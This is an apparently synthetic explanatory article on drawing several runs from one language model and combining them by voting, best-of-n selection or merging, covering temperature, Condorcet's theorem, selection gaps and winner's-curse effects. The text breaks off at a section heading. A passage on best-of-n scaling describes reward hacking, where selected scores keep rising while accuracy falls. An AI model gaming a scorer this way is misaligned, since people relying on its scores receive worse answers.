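# Sampling several reports from one language model and aggregating them into a final judgement

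## How sampling and aggregating reports works

A large language model writes text by computing probabilities for what comes next and drawing from them at random, so the same request can produce a different answer each time. Sampling and aggregation uses this variation by running one model several times on the same input and turning the outputs into a single result. This can be done by counting votes, picking one output, or having a model write a new one from all of them.

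The practice developed on problems with checkable answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) drew 100 programs per task from Codex, an early OpenAI code-writing model, and found that at least one usually worked even on tasks where a single attempt usually failed. A year later, a team at Google named voting over repeated answers "self-consistency". People now apply the same idea to written assessments, such as reviews of code or scientific papers, where nobody has an answer key when the assessment is made.

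Suppose a programmer submits a code change to a shared project, and a language model writes a review listing the problems it finds. The project runs the model five times, but the programmer should receive only one review. In three of the reviews, the model correctly reports that a new loop skips the last entry of a list. In the fourth, it wrongly reports that the loop skips the first entry. In the fifth, it doesn't mention the loop but correctly reports that the code opens a file and never closes it. Each complete output is a *run*, or sample, and a run that consists of a written assessment is a *report*. *Aggregation* is any step that turns the five reports into one.

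Real reviews differ at least this much. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test set of 1,000 code changes from GitHub, with known problems to find. Only 27 of those problems turned up in all five independent runs of one model.

### Tokens, temperature and top-p

A language model writes in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the logits into probabilities, draws one token, and appends it to the text, which becomes the input for the next step. The probability of a whole output is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which depends on all the text before that token.

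Temperature enters at the conversion. If token $i$ has logit $u_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

This is the softmax function with its inputs divided by the temperature $T$. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures concentrate more probability on the most probable token, and higher temperatures spread it more evenly. Division by zero is undefined, so at a temperature of 0 software takes the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

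Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced it as nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, because they had traced incoherent text to the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together are sampled too often.

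Suppose the model has written "The new loop skips the" and only four tokens could come next. The logits and probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Next token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| last | 1.61 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| first | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| empty | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0 |
| next | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0 |

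"Last" is twice as likely as "first" at temperature 1, four times as likely at 0.5, and only 1.4 times as likely at 2. With top-p at 0.7 and temperature 1, only "last" and "first" are kept, because "last" alone has a probability of 0.50, below the threshold, and the two together have 0.75. If the software applies temperature before top-p, the two settings interact, and the same threshold of 0.7 keeps one token at temperature 0.5, two at temperature 1 and three at temperature 2. The effect on the accuracy of a vote has to be measured by experiment, and a later section discusses it.

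Users cannot always change these settings. The documentation for the Kimi models lists both as fixed for kimi-k2.6, with top-p at 0.95. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ignores them. A developer who requested a temperature of 0.1 from a GPT-5 model got an error stating that the model supports only the default of 1, according to the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*. Repeated runs of such models still differ, but users cannot adjust how much.

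### Why two runs on one prompt differ

Most of the difference between runs comes from randomly sampling each token. With the temperature-1 probabilities in the column above, two runs with identical text up to this point pick the same next token only about 35% of the time (the sum of the squared probabilities). After they pick different tokens, the runs keep differing because every later probability depends on the preceding text. For example, a review that has said "first" goes on to explain a bug at the start of the list. A report of several hundred tokens has many points where runs can diverge like this, though at most positions one token is close to certain.

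On ordinary servers, a model's answers can vary even at temperature zero, which should make them identical. In a 2025 experiment described in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman. They got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

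The outputs varied because computers round when they add numbers of different sizes, so the order of addition affects the last digits of a sum. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order of addition. When two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a difference in the last digits can change which one ranks higher. After the engineers rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

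### Voting, selection and merging

**Voting** keeps the final answers and throws away the rest. In the procedure of Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, the model reasons in writing before it answers. The user draws $m$ runs, a small program cuts the final answer $a_i$ out of each (in their experiments, whatever followed the words "The answer is"), and the result is the answer that occurs most often:

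$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ equals 1 when run $i$ gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. Two runs that reach 18 by different reasoning count as two votes for 18. The winner needs only a plurality, although many papers call this majority voting. If five runs answer 18, 18, 26, 14 and 9, then 18 wins with two votes. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave that run, adjusted for length. On a set of school mathematics problems, the weighted vote scored 74.1% and the plain count 74.4%, because the model rated its right and wrong runs as about equally likely. Other variants replace the single vote with a ranking of several answers, and *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes their gains over plurality as modest.

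A plurality vote needs answers that a program can compare for equality, such as multiple-choice letters, short facts, exact numerical results, and verdicts like "accept" or "reject". For scores on a scale, the mean or median is often better, because 7 and 8 out of 10 nearly agree but a plurality vote counts them as different answers. For example, the severity scores 3, 6, 7, 7 and 8 have a mean of 6.2, while the median and the most common score are both 7.

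Voting on whole reviews doesn't work, because no two are identical and each would get one vote. Votes can instead be counted for each finding. Cursor, a maker of coding tools, launched its review product Bugbot with a procedure of this kind, which a user quoted in the forum thread *Bug bot efficiency*. Bugbot ran eight passes over a change, each with the parts of the change in a different random order, grouped similar bugs, and discarded any bug that only one pass had found. It then merged each group into a single description and had another model check for false alarms. Applied to the five reviews above, a rule like this keeps the skipped last entry, which has three votes, and drops the false claim about the first entry. It also drops the unclosed file, a real defect with only one vote.

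**Selection** returns one of the runs unchanged. In one version, called best-of-n, each run gets a score and the software returns the run with the highest. The score may come from a reward model, which is a separate model trained to rate answers, or from the generating model's own probabilities. Chen and colleagues chose the program whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, which beat picking at random. Using the sum instead of the average could do slightly worse than random. Every extra token lowers the sum, so it penalises longer programs.

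A judge model can replace the score by reading all the candidates side by side and choosing one. Universal Self-Consistency uses a *same-model selector*, meaning that the model that wrote the candidates also judges them, and asks it to choose the most coherent one.

Selection suits free text whose parts depend on one another, because joining halves of two samples rarely produces a working program or a valid proof. It is wasteful for lists of findings, because it discards any finding that appears only in the other reports. None of the five reviews mentions both the loop and the file, so the programmer hears about only one of them, whichever review the judge picks.

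In **merging**, the software joins all the runs into one input, usually with the original task, and a model writes a new output from them. For mathematics problems, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, warned the model that any, all or none of the attempts might be correct, and told it to fix mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas into a final solution. For code review, Zeng and colleagues joined up to ten independent reports and made one more call to a model, which kept the valid points and discarded the wrong ones. Merging raised their combined score for precision and completeness by up to 43.67%.

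Merging works best for lists of findings and long reports, since it can combine a loop bug found in one review with an unclosed file found in another. It requires at least one extra pass over a long input (*Think in Parallel, Answer as One*, 2025). It is also the only form of aggregation whose result can contain something that was in none of the runs, either a correct solution assembled from partly correct ones or a new mistake.

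### Measuring the result

Single-run accuracy, or pass@1, is the share of inputs on which one run is correct, averaged over runs. The accuracy of the vote is the share of inputs on which the vote returns a correct answer, and the accuracy of the selected run is the share on which the selector does.

Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of inputs for which at least one of $k$ runs is correct. Drawing exactly $k$ runs per input and checking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues therefore drew a larger number $n$ of runs (200 in their case, for $k$ up to 100), counted the $c$ correct ones, and computed for each input

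$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The estimate of pass@k is the average of this quantity over all inputs. The ratio of the two binomial coefficients is the chance that $k$ runs picked from the $n$ without replacement are all wrong. With five runs, two of them correct, and $k = 3$, one of the ten ways to pick three runs contains only wrong ones, so the estimate is 0.9. The more obvious formula $1-(1-c/n)^k$ gives 0.78 here and is too low on average. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) says that the runs must be independent draws and that $n$ must be reasonably large relative to $k$. It also warns against the misuse of taking $n$ to be the number of tests run on a single program.

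Coverage describes what an all-knowing selector would achieve, one that spots the correct run whenever there is one. Real selectors fall short of it. The *selection gap* is coverage minus the accuracy of the single answer that is returned; Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call it the identifiability gap. The results of Zhao and colleagues allow the calculation for several methods on the same samples, eight runs of the small model Qwen3-1.7B on the 30 questions of a 2025 American mathematics competition:

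| What is returned | Accuracy (%) | Selection gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One run, no aggregation | 35.68 | 25.70 |
| Run with the highest reward-model score (72B scorer) | 40.35 | 21.03 |
| Merged answer, same model, no extra training | 44.85 | 16.53 |
| Plurality vote | 45.89 | 15.49 |
| Merged answer, model trained to merge | 50.00 | 11.38 |
| *Coverage (pass@8)* | *61.38* | |

One question is worth 3.3 points on a set this small, so it means little whether the vote or the untrained merge scored higher. The gap between coverage and the accuracy of the final answer is much too large to be noise, and it appears elsewhere. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex that solved 37.7% of programming tasks in a single run. With 100 runs, coverage was 77.5%, but the program with the highest average log-probability was correct on only 44.5% of tasks, a gap of 33 points. On *LoHoSearch* (2026),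 a set of very hard web-search questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's coverage rose from 9.3% with one run to 38.3% with 16. The best of three aggregation methods, which returned the answer with the highest model confidence, reached 24.6%.

Coverage, the share of questions that at least one run gets right, is the upper limit on the accuracy of voting and selection. Merging can in principle exceed that limit, because it can produce a right answer even when every run was wrong.

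Reviews are naturally scored by defect, since a whole review is seldom simply right or wrong. Together, the five reviews above find both real defects in the change, while a vote on their findings returns only one, a gap of 50 percentage points. Coverage doesn't measure false alarms, so combining all five reviews would also score 100%, even though the result would include the false claim about the first entry.

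### What "independent" means here

Researchers call the runs independent because none of them sees another. For an input $x$, which includes the prompt, and outputs $y_1, \ldots, y_n$, the joint probability is a plain product:

$$P(y_1, \ldots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x)$$

A procedure breaks this condition if its second run reads the first review and improves on it, because the second review is then a revision rather than a separate sample.

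The bar before $x$ means that the runs are independent *given* one model, one prompt and one input, all of which they share. If the code change calls a function defined in a file that the model never received, all five reviewers lack that file. If training left the model with a wrong belief about a programming library, every run starts with that belief. The programmer does not know how often the model errs on this particular change, so one bad review is a reason to trust the other four less. If the programmer already knew that rate, one bad review would give no information about the next.

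## What probability theory predicts

Runs that are independent given their input are like jurors who vote without conferring. The French mathematician Condorcet analysed such juries in 1785, and people still use his theorem to argue for polling a model several times. The theorem covers questions with two possible answers. Similar calculations give less encouraging results when there are more possible answers or when a judge replaces the vote.

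### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a question has two possible answers, such as "accept" and "reject", and every run gives the right one with probability $p$. With an odd number $n$ of runs, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term of the sum is the chance that exactly $k$ runs are right. For five runs at $p = 0.6$, the chances of three, four and five right runs are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the probability of a correct majority is 0.683. It rises to 0.753 with eleven runs and about 0.98 with 101. For any $p$ above one half, it approaches 1 as $n$ grows.

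If independent runs are each right with a probability $p$ below one half, a majority vote is less accurate than a single run, and adding runs makes it worse. At $p = 0.4$, the majority is right with probability 0.317 for five runs and about 0.02 for 101 runs.

The $p$ in the theorem is the model's accuracy on a single question, which can differ greatly from its average accuracy across questions. For example, a model with $p = 0.9$ on half of a set of questions and $p = 0.3$ on the other half has an average accuracy of 0.6. A majority vote of five runs scores 0.99 on the easy half and 0.16 on the hard half, or 0.58 overall, which is slightly worse than a single run. As the number of runs grows, the vote's overall accuracy approaches 0.50, because it gets nearly every easy question right and nearly every hard one wrong.

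### The vote converges to the modal answer

With more than two possible answers, an answer doesn't need a probability above one half to win the vote. As runs accumulate, the share of runs giving each answer approaches that answer's probability. The vote therefore converges on the *modal answer*, the one the model gives most often to that question at fixed settings, whether or not it is correct.

Suppose the programmer asks the model which line of the program causes a crash at startup and which line causes a crash at login. For the startup crash, 40% of runs name the correct line and 35% name the same wrong line. For the login crash, 30% name the correct line and 45% name the same wrong line. For each crash, the remaining 25% of runs each name a different wrong line. If the software breaks ties at random, the chances are as follows.

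| Runs | Startup: vote right | Startup: coverage | Login: vote right | Login: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| 25 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Ten runs on the login crash nearly always include the correct line, but the probability that the vote returns it tends to zero as the number of runs grows. That probability first rises slightly, from 0.30 with one run to 0.33 with five, because scattered answers rarely win a vote of that size.

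For the startup crash, the vote eventually settles on the correct line, but this takes many runs. The number of runs needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of that lead. The correct line leads by only five percentage points, so the programmer would need about 800 runs for a 95% chance of the right result. The programmer also cannot tell from the vote counts which result to trust, because the wrong line has a wider lead at login than the correct line has at startup.

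Over a whole set of questions, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions whose modal answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this share the modal ceiling. If $a_q^*$ is the modal answer to question $q$ and $c_q$ the correct one, the ceiling is

$$\pi_{\text{mode}} = \mathbb{P}_q\left[a_q^* = c_q\right]$$

The number of runs doesn't appear in it. Bay and Yearick compared the vote with coverage, using logs of repeated runs that other research groups had released. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH-500 contains harder competition problems.

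| Model and test | Runs per question | One run | Vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 256 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

The selection gap is 13 points for the 8B model on GSM8K and 43 points for the 1B model on MATH-500. In the second case, the vote had almost stopped improving by 64 runs. The 1B model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the MATH-500 questions, so more than half of the questions the vote got right were ones where most runs were wrong but gave different answers.

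These are small models from 2024, but the gap persists in newer ones, at least on factual questions. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), 32 runs of Qwen3-14B reached a coverage of 0.879 on TriviaQA, while the vote scored 0.771. On SimpleQA, a much harder set of short factual questions, coverage was 0.246 and the vote scored 0.077. Runs were also selected by their score on a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity. Choosing the run with the highest score did about as well as the vote on both sets.

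Coverage includes lucky guesses, so part of each gap may be due to luck. Ten random guesses at a question with four options include the right one 94% of the time. Answers on GSM8K are often small whole numbers, so at least one of 10,000 runs could easily be right by chance.

A selector that compares the reasoning behind the answers can sometimes beat the modal ceiling. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, studied groups of small models working together. They arranged the models' reasoning steps in a tree and had a judge compare the evidence at each point where the paths split. They had trained this judge not to follow the majority. On questions where the majority was wrong and a minority right, the vote scores zero by definition, but the judge chose the right answer on 65% of such questions in GSM8K and 82%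 in a set of competition problems. Over all questions, it scored about three points higher than the vote. An ordinary model judge, asked to choose among the same answers, did about as well as the vote.

### How many runs a vote needs

Bay and Yearick recommend stopping once the number of runs is on the order of the *effective number of answers*, $1/\sum_a p_a^2$, where $p_a$ is the probability of answer $a$. It equals 4 when the model gives four answers with equal probability, and less when some of the four are more likely than others. On MATH-500 its median was about 13.

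The rule describes the average over a test set better than it describes a single hard question. For a single question, the gap between the two leading answers matters more than the number of answers. Both crashes above have an effective number of answers of about 3.5, but the vote on the startup crash keeps improving for hundreds of runs, while the vote on the login crash soon gets worse.

When the correct answer to a question has a clear lead, the vote's error shrinks exponentially with the number of runs. The average error over a large test falls more slowly because some of its questions are near-ties. *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports that error over a dataset follows power laws, so each further halving of the avoidable error multiplies the number of runs needed by a constant factor. The paper proposes using more runs on difficult questions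 and fewer on easy ones. On a question like the login crash, extra runs only make the vote more likely to be wrong.

For written reviews, each possible finding has its own probability of appearing in a run. Suppose a real defect appears in 30% of runs. A rule that keeps findings reported in at least two of eight runs will keep this defect 74% of the time, while a rule that requires at least five will keep it only 6% of the time. The two-of-eight rule also removes most rare mistakes. A false alarm that appears in 5% of runs is kept 6% of the time. But a false alarm that appears in 30% of runs is kept as often as the real defect. Voting therefore helps only to the extent that true claims recur more often than false ones.

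### The effective number of samples

Survey statisticians have a formula for people who resemble each other. Five interviews in one household carry less information about a city than five interviews in different households, because members of a household tend to give similar answers. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers from the same household, then $n$ interviews there estimate the city's average as precisely as

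$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. As $n$ grows, this number approaches $1/\rho$. Bay and Yearick apply the formula to language models, with a question as the household and its runs as the members. On the GSM8K and MATH logs they estimate $\rho$ at between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.4, five runs count as 1.9, and no number of runs counts as more than 2.5.

The correlation between runs comes from pooling questions of different difficulty, so it does not mean that a vote of five runs is equivalent to a vote of two.

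Take one question that the model answers correctly in 90% of runs and another that it answers correctly in 10%. Suppose that someone picks one of the two at random, without knowing which, and sees a right answer. The question is probably the easy one, so the chance that the next run is right rises from 0.50 to 0.82. In general, if $\theta$ is the success rate on a question and $s$ is its average over questions,

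$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\theta)}{s(1-s)}$$

which is $0.16/0.25 = 0.64$ for these two questions. The correlation would vanish if the observer knew which question it was.

Bay and Yearick could separate the two kinds of correlation on MATH-500 because the log contained five sessions of 256 runs per question. Differences in difficulty between questions gave a correlation of 0.40. They also checked whether a question's success rate varied between sessions more than expected by chance, and found a correlation within a question of about 0.0007. At that value, 256 runs on one question are equivalent to 217 independent runs, and five runs to 4.99.

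The formula therefore limits the estimate of a benchmark score. Running each of the 500 questions 256 times takes 128,000 runs, and estimates the model's accuracy on questions of this kind about as precisely as 1,240 different questions with one run each. Someone who wants a better estimate should add questions. (Anyone who cares only about those particular 500 still gains precision from more runs.)

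The model's most common answer limits the vote, so a vote can fail badly even when its runs are independent. The missing file in the code-review example causes a *shared error*, a mistake that recurs across runs because its cause recurs. The missing file makes a correct review of that code change less likely, perhaps so much that a wrong finding becomes the most common one, but the runs remain independent. A measured correlation near zero is therefore not evidence that the vote is right.

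### Accepting an answer that passes a check

A proof checker can reliably recognise a correct formal proof, but most judges sometimes accept wrong answers.

Suppose that a run is correct with probability $p$, and that the judge accepts a correct answer with probability $t$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. A run is then both correct and acceptable to the judge with probability $pt$, and wrong but acceptable with probability $(1-p)f$. The chance that an accepted answer is right is

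$$q = \frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

This formula does not depend on the number of runs. Software that discards a rejected answer and draws another starts afresh each time, so on a given question the judge's approval is equally strong evidence on the first run and the fortieth.

Suppose each run gives a right answer with probability $p = 0.2$, and the software accepts right answers with probability $t = 0.9$ and wrong ones with probability $f = 0.3$. An accepted answer is then right with probability $0.18/0.42 = 0.43$. The probability of getting at least one accepted answer is 0.42 with one run and 0.93 with five independent runs. The extra runs raise the probability of returning a right answer from 0.18 to 0.40, and of returning a wrong one from 0.24 to 0.53.

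A judge that makes the same mistakes as the model is nearly useless. If the judge accepts 80% of the wrong answers ($f = 0.8$), then $q = 0.18/0.82 = 0.22$, compared with 0.20 for a single unchecked run. Using the generating model as its own judge carries this risk, and a later section covers the experiments.

The same relation is clearer in odds:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{t}{f}$$

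One acceptance by the judge multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $t/f$, where $t$ is the share of correct answers the judge accepts and $f$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Raising the probability of a right answer from $p = 0.2$ to 90% requires a ratio of 36, so a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers can accept at most 2.5% of wrong ones. Asking the judge again helps with errors that vary between readings, but not with a misunderstanding that it repeats every time.

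A judge can also filter the runs before a vote. On the login crash, a judge with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$ accepts the correct line in 27% of all runs and the leading wrong line in 13.5%, so a vote among the accepted answers will select the correct line. At $f = 0.8$, the wrong line is accepted in 36% of all runs and still wins. The filter corrects the vote only if $t/f$ is larger than the ratio of the leading wrong answer's frequency to the correct answer's, which is 1.5 here.

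These calculations concern a single question. Across a mixture of questions, answers that pass after many attempts are less likely to be right than those that pass early, because the easy questions tend to get a passing answer first. Suppose half the questions have $p = 0.8$ and half have $p = 0.05$, again with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$. Then 69% of the answers that pass on the first run are right, compared with 16% of those that pass only on the fifth, since nearly all the questions without a passing answer by then are hard.

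*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this pattern in programs written by models of that time. The study used the ordinary unit tests of two programming benchmarks as the judge, and much more thorough tests to establish which programs worked. The share of faulty programs among those returned rose with the number of attempts. Weaker models also wrote more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the thorough ones. Some models could not have matched a single run of GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because their programs that passed the ordinary tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's untested programs.

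Whether another attempt is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores $-c$, returning an accepted answer raises the score on average only when $q > c/(1+c)$. For $c = 4$ the threshold is 0.8. In the mixture above with $c = 1$, the threshold is 0.5, so answers accepted on the first run are worth returning, but those that pass only on the second run are not, because they are right 48% of the time. Stroebl and colleagues computed the best number of attempts from their data and found that it was often below 10, even with no penalty for computation. At $c = 4$ it was five or fewer for all four of the Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, and at high enough values of $c$ it was zero. The exact numbers are specific to those models and tests, but the limit applies to any judge that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

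### Taking the highest of many scores

Best-of-n picks the answer with the highest score instead of relying on a verdict. A score can be high because the answer is good or because the scorer overrated it. Selecting the highest score favours both, so the winner is usually worse than its score suggests, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

In the simplest case, the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Half the variation in scores is then real, and on average half of the winner's score is too. The best of five runs has an average score of 1.64 and an average quality of 0.82. For the best of 100 the figures are 3.55 and 1.77. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the general formula for programs that propose changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best. If errors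 average zero, the overstatement is

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\, M_n$$

Here $h^2$ is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real quality, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $M_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. This maximum grows slowly, from 1.16 for five draws to 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. It never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses in its analysis of best-of-n.

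The winner's curse alone does not make additional runs harmful. In the example, the top-scoring answer of 100 is overrated by more than the top-scoring of five, but it is also better. Additional runs lower the quality of the selected answer only if answers with the very highest scores are worse than answers with merely high scores.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) makes this condition precise. Rank all possible answers to a question by score, from $u = 0$ for the lowest to $u = 1$ for the highest, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality at rank $u$. The expected quality of the best of $n$ is

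$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

As $n$ grows, the weight $n u^{n-1}$ shifts towards $u = 1$. The effect of each new run depends mainly on the slope of $Q$ near rank $1 - 1/n$, which is the 90th percentile for ten runs and the 99th for 100. $V_n$ never falls as runs are added if $Q$ never falls as rank increases. A scorer can be reliable over the lower nine tenths of the range and still lead to a poor choice from 100 runs.

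This can happen when scores vary more for wrong answers than for right ones. Suppose half the runs are right, and scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for right answers and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for wrong ones. Right answers usually score higher, and an answer that scores 1 is right 69% of the time. But an answer that scores 4 is right only 14% of the time, because right answers rarely score that high.

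| Runs, half of them right | Average top score among right answers | Average top score among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 2.16 | 2.33 |
| 100 | 3.25 | 4.50 |

With four runs, the selected answer is more often right than wrong, but with 100 it is usually wrong. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses best-of-n as this kind of contest between the upper tails of two score distributions. It distinguishes four patterns of growth, including steady improvement and *reward hacking*, in which the selected score keeps rising while accuracy falls. For normally distributed scores, it finds that reward hacking can occur when the scores of wrong answers vary widely.

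Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues observed the decline on GSM8K in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026). They stored 512 answers to each of 1,319 test questions from three small models and scored them with OASST-RM-2.1, an older reward model with 1.4 billion parameters. The average score of the selected answer rose with every increase in $n$, but accuracy sometimes peaked and then fell.

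The decline comes more from the scorer than from the selection rule. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that, up to a constant factor, best-of-n is as good as any method with the same samples and scores for maximising the *win rate*, which is how often the chosen answer beats a comparison answer. This result also covers accuracy when answers are either right or wrong. The guarantee still includes a term for reward hacking, because a larger $n$ makes the chosen answer more likely to be one whose score is wrong.

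The same problem arises when selection happens partway through an answer, as in beam search, where software scores several partial answers and continues only the best. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) shows that a noisy scorer introduces a systematic overestimate in beam search, which grows with the number of candidates.

### Choosing the number of runs for best-of-n

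One cannot find the best $n$ from the scores alone, so the direct approach is to try several values on questions with known answers. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) tune $n$ this way in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, but their method requires knowing the true quality of every sampled answer.

Schweisthal and colleagues estimate the accuracy of best-of-n using only one graded answer per question and a pool of ungraded runs, which shows how each graded answer ranks. If an answer outscores a share $u$ of fresh runs, best-of-n is $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely to return it as a single run is. For $n = 10$, that factor is 3.9 for an answer at the 90th percentile and 0.02 for one at the median. Averaging the grades with these weights estimates the accuracy of best-of-10 without grading any best-of-10 answers. Their full method also uses a second model's predictions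 of the grades to reduce noise, and uses the real grades to correct errors in those predictions.

Two rules have been proposed for choosing $n$, the number of runs to aggregate. Under *value maximisation*, the user picks the $n$ with the highest estimated accuracy, but noise in the estimates can lead to a poor choice. Under *safe improvement*, the user computes a lower confidence bound on the gain over a single run for each $n$ and picks the $n$ with the highest bound, or stays with one run if no bound is above zero. With enough data and a 95% confidence level, the chance of ending up worse than a single run is at most about 5%.

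Their experiment shows how much data is "enough". With 3,973 graded questions and the old reward model as scorer, safe improvement chose a harmful $n$ in 12% of repetitions for a Llama model and 14% for a Qwen model when $n$ could go up to 256. These rates count any loss, however small. The rates rose to 24% and 33% when $n$ could go up to 512. At large $n$, almost all the weight falls on the few graded answers that rank near the top, and at $n = 256$ the 3,973 grades carried only as much information as about 25. Safe improvement still led to fewer harmful choices than value maximisation, and both rules did much better than always taking the best of 256.

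Reviews rarely come with known correct answers, so a rule that needs no grades would suit written reports better. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* offers one that uses only the shape of the score distribution to estimate the risk of drawing too many runs. The rule assumes that right and wrong answers form two separate groups of scores, with the right ones higher. Checking that assumption requires graded answers, so a project that wanted to use the rule for code reviews would have to grade some reviews by hand.

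## Voting experiments on questions with a known answer

Researchers can check the winning answer of each vote against an answer key to measure how much voting improves accuracy. In 2022, voting often raised accuracy by ten percentage points or more. Newer models usually gain less, mainly because they make fewer mistakes, but voting can still add several points on hard questions.

### The first experiments

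Wang and colleagues tested four families of language models, giving each a few solved examples with written reasoning and then the question. They drew 40 runs per question, took the vote, and compared it with a single greedy answer. These are the results for GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems:

| Model | Greedy answer (%) | Vote of 40 (%) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 4.1 | 7.3 | 3% |
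| LaMDA (137 billion) | 17.1 | 27.7 | 13% |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 56.5 | 74.4 | 41% |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-002 (175 billion) | 60.1 | 78.0 | 45% |

Voting helped the stronger models most. UL2 got nearly every question wrong, and a model that weak seldom gives the right answer more often than any wrong one. Gains were smaller on commonsense questions, where PaLM improved by 1.7 points on one set and 6.3 on another.

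*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct make up to 250 independent attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, one of the paper's test sets. These are real problems reported on GitHub that a model has to fix by editing the code, and the project's own tests decided whether an attempt worked. The share of problems solved by at least one attempt rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. The experiment involved no vote, so the 56% is what a user would get if the tests were available to pick out a working fix.

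Mathematics problems have no such tests, so the researchers tried a plurality vote, a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model. On 128 problems from the MATH set, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 runs to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4%. Coverage rose more because it includes correct answers that turn up only once in a thousand runs, which are too rare to win a vote.

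Some of that coverage could be luck, since a run can reach the right number by bad reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions that were marked correct and found sound reasoning in 96. Even on problems that the model solved in at most a tenth of its runs, 11 of 15 solutions were sound, and three of the other four were for a problem whose answer key was wrong. So a good judge of reasoning would have had sound solutions to choose from.

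### When extra runs lower accuracy

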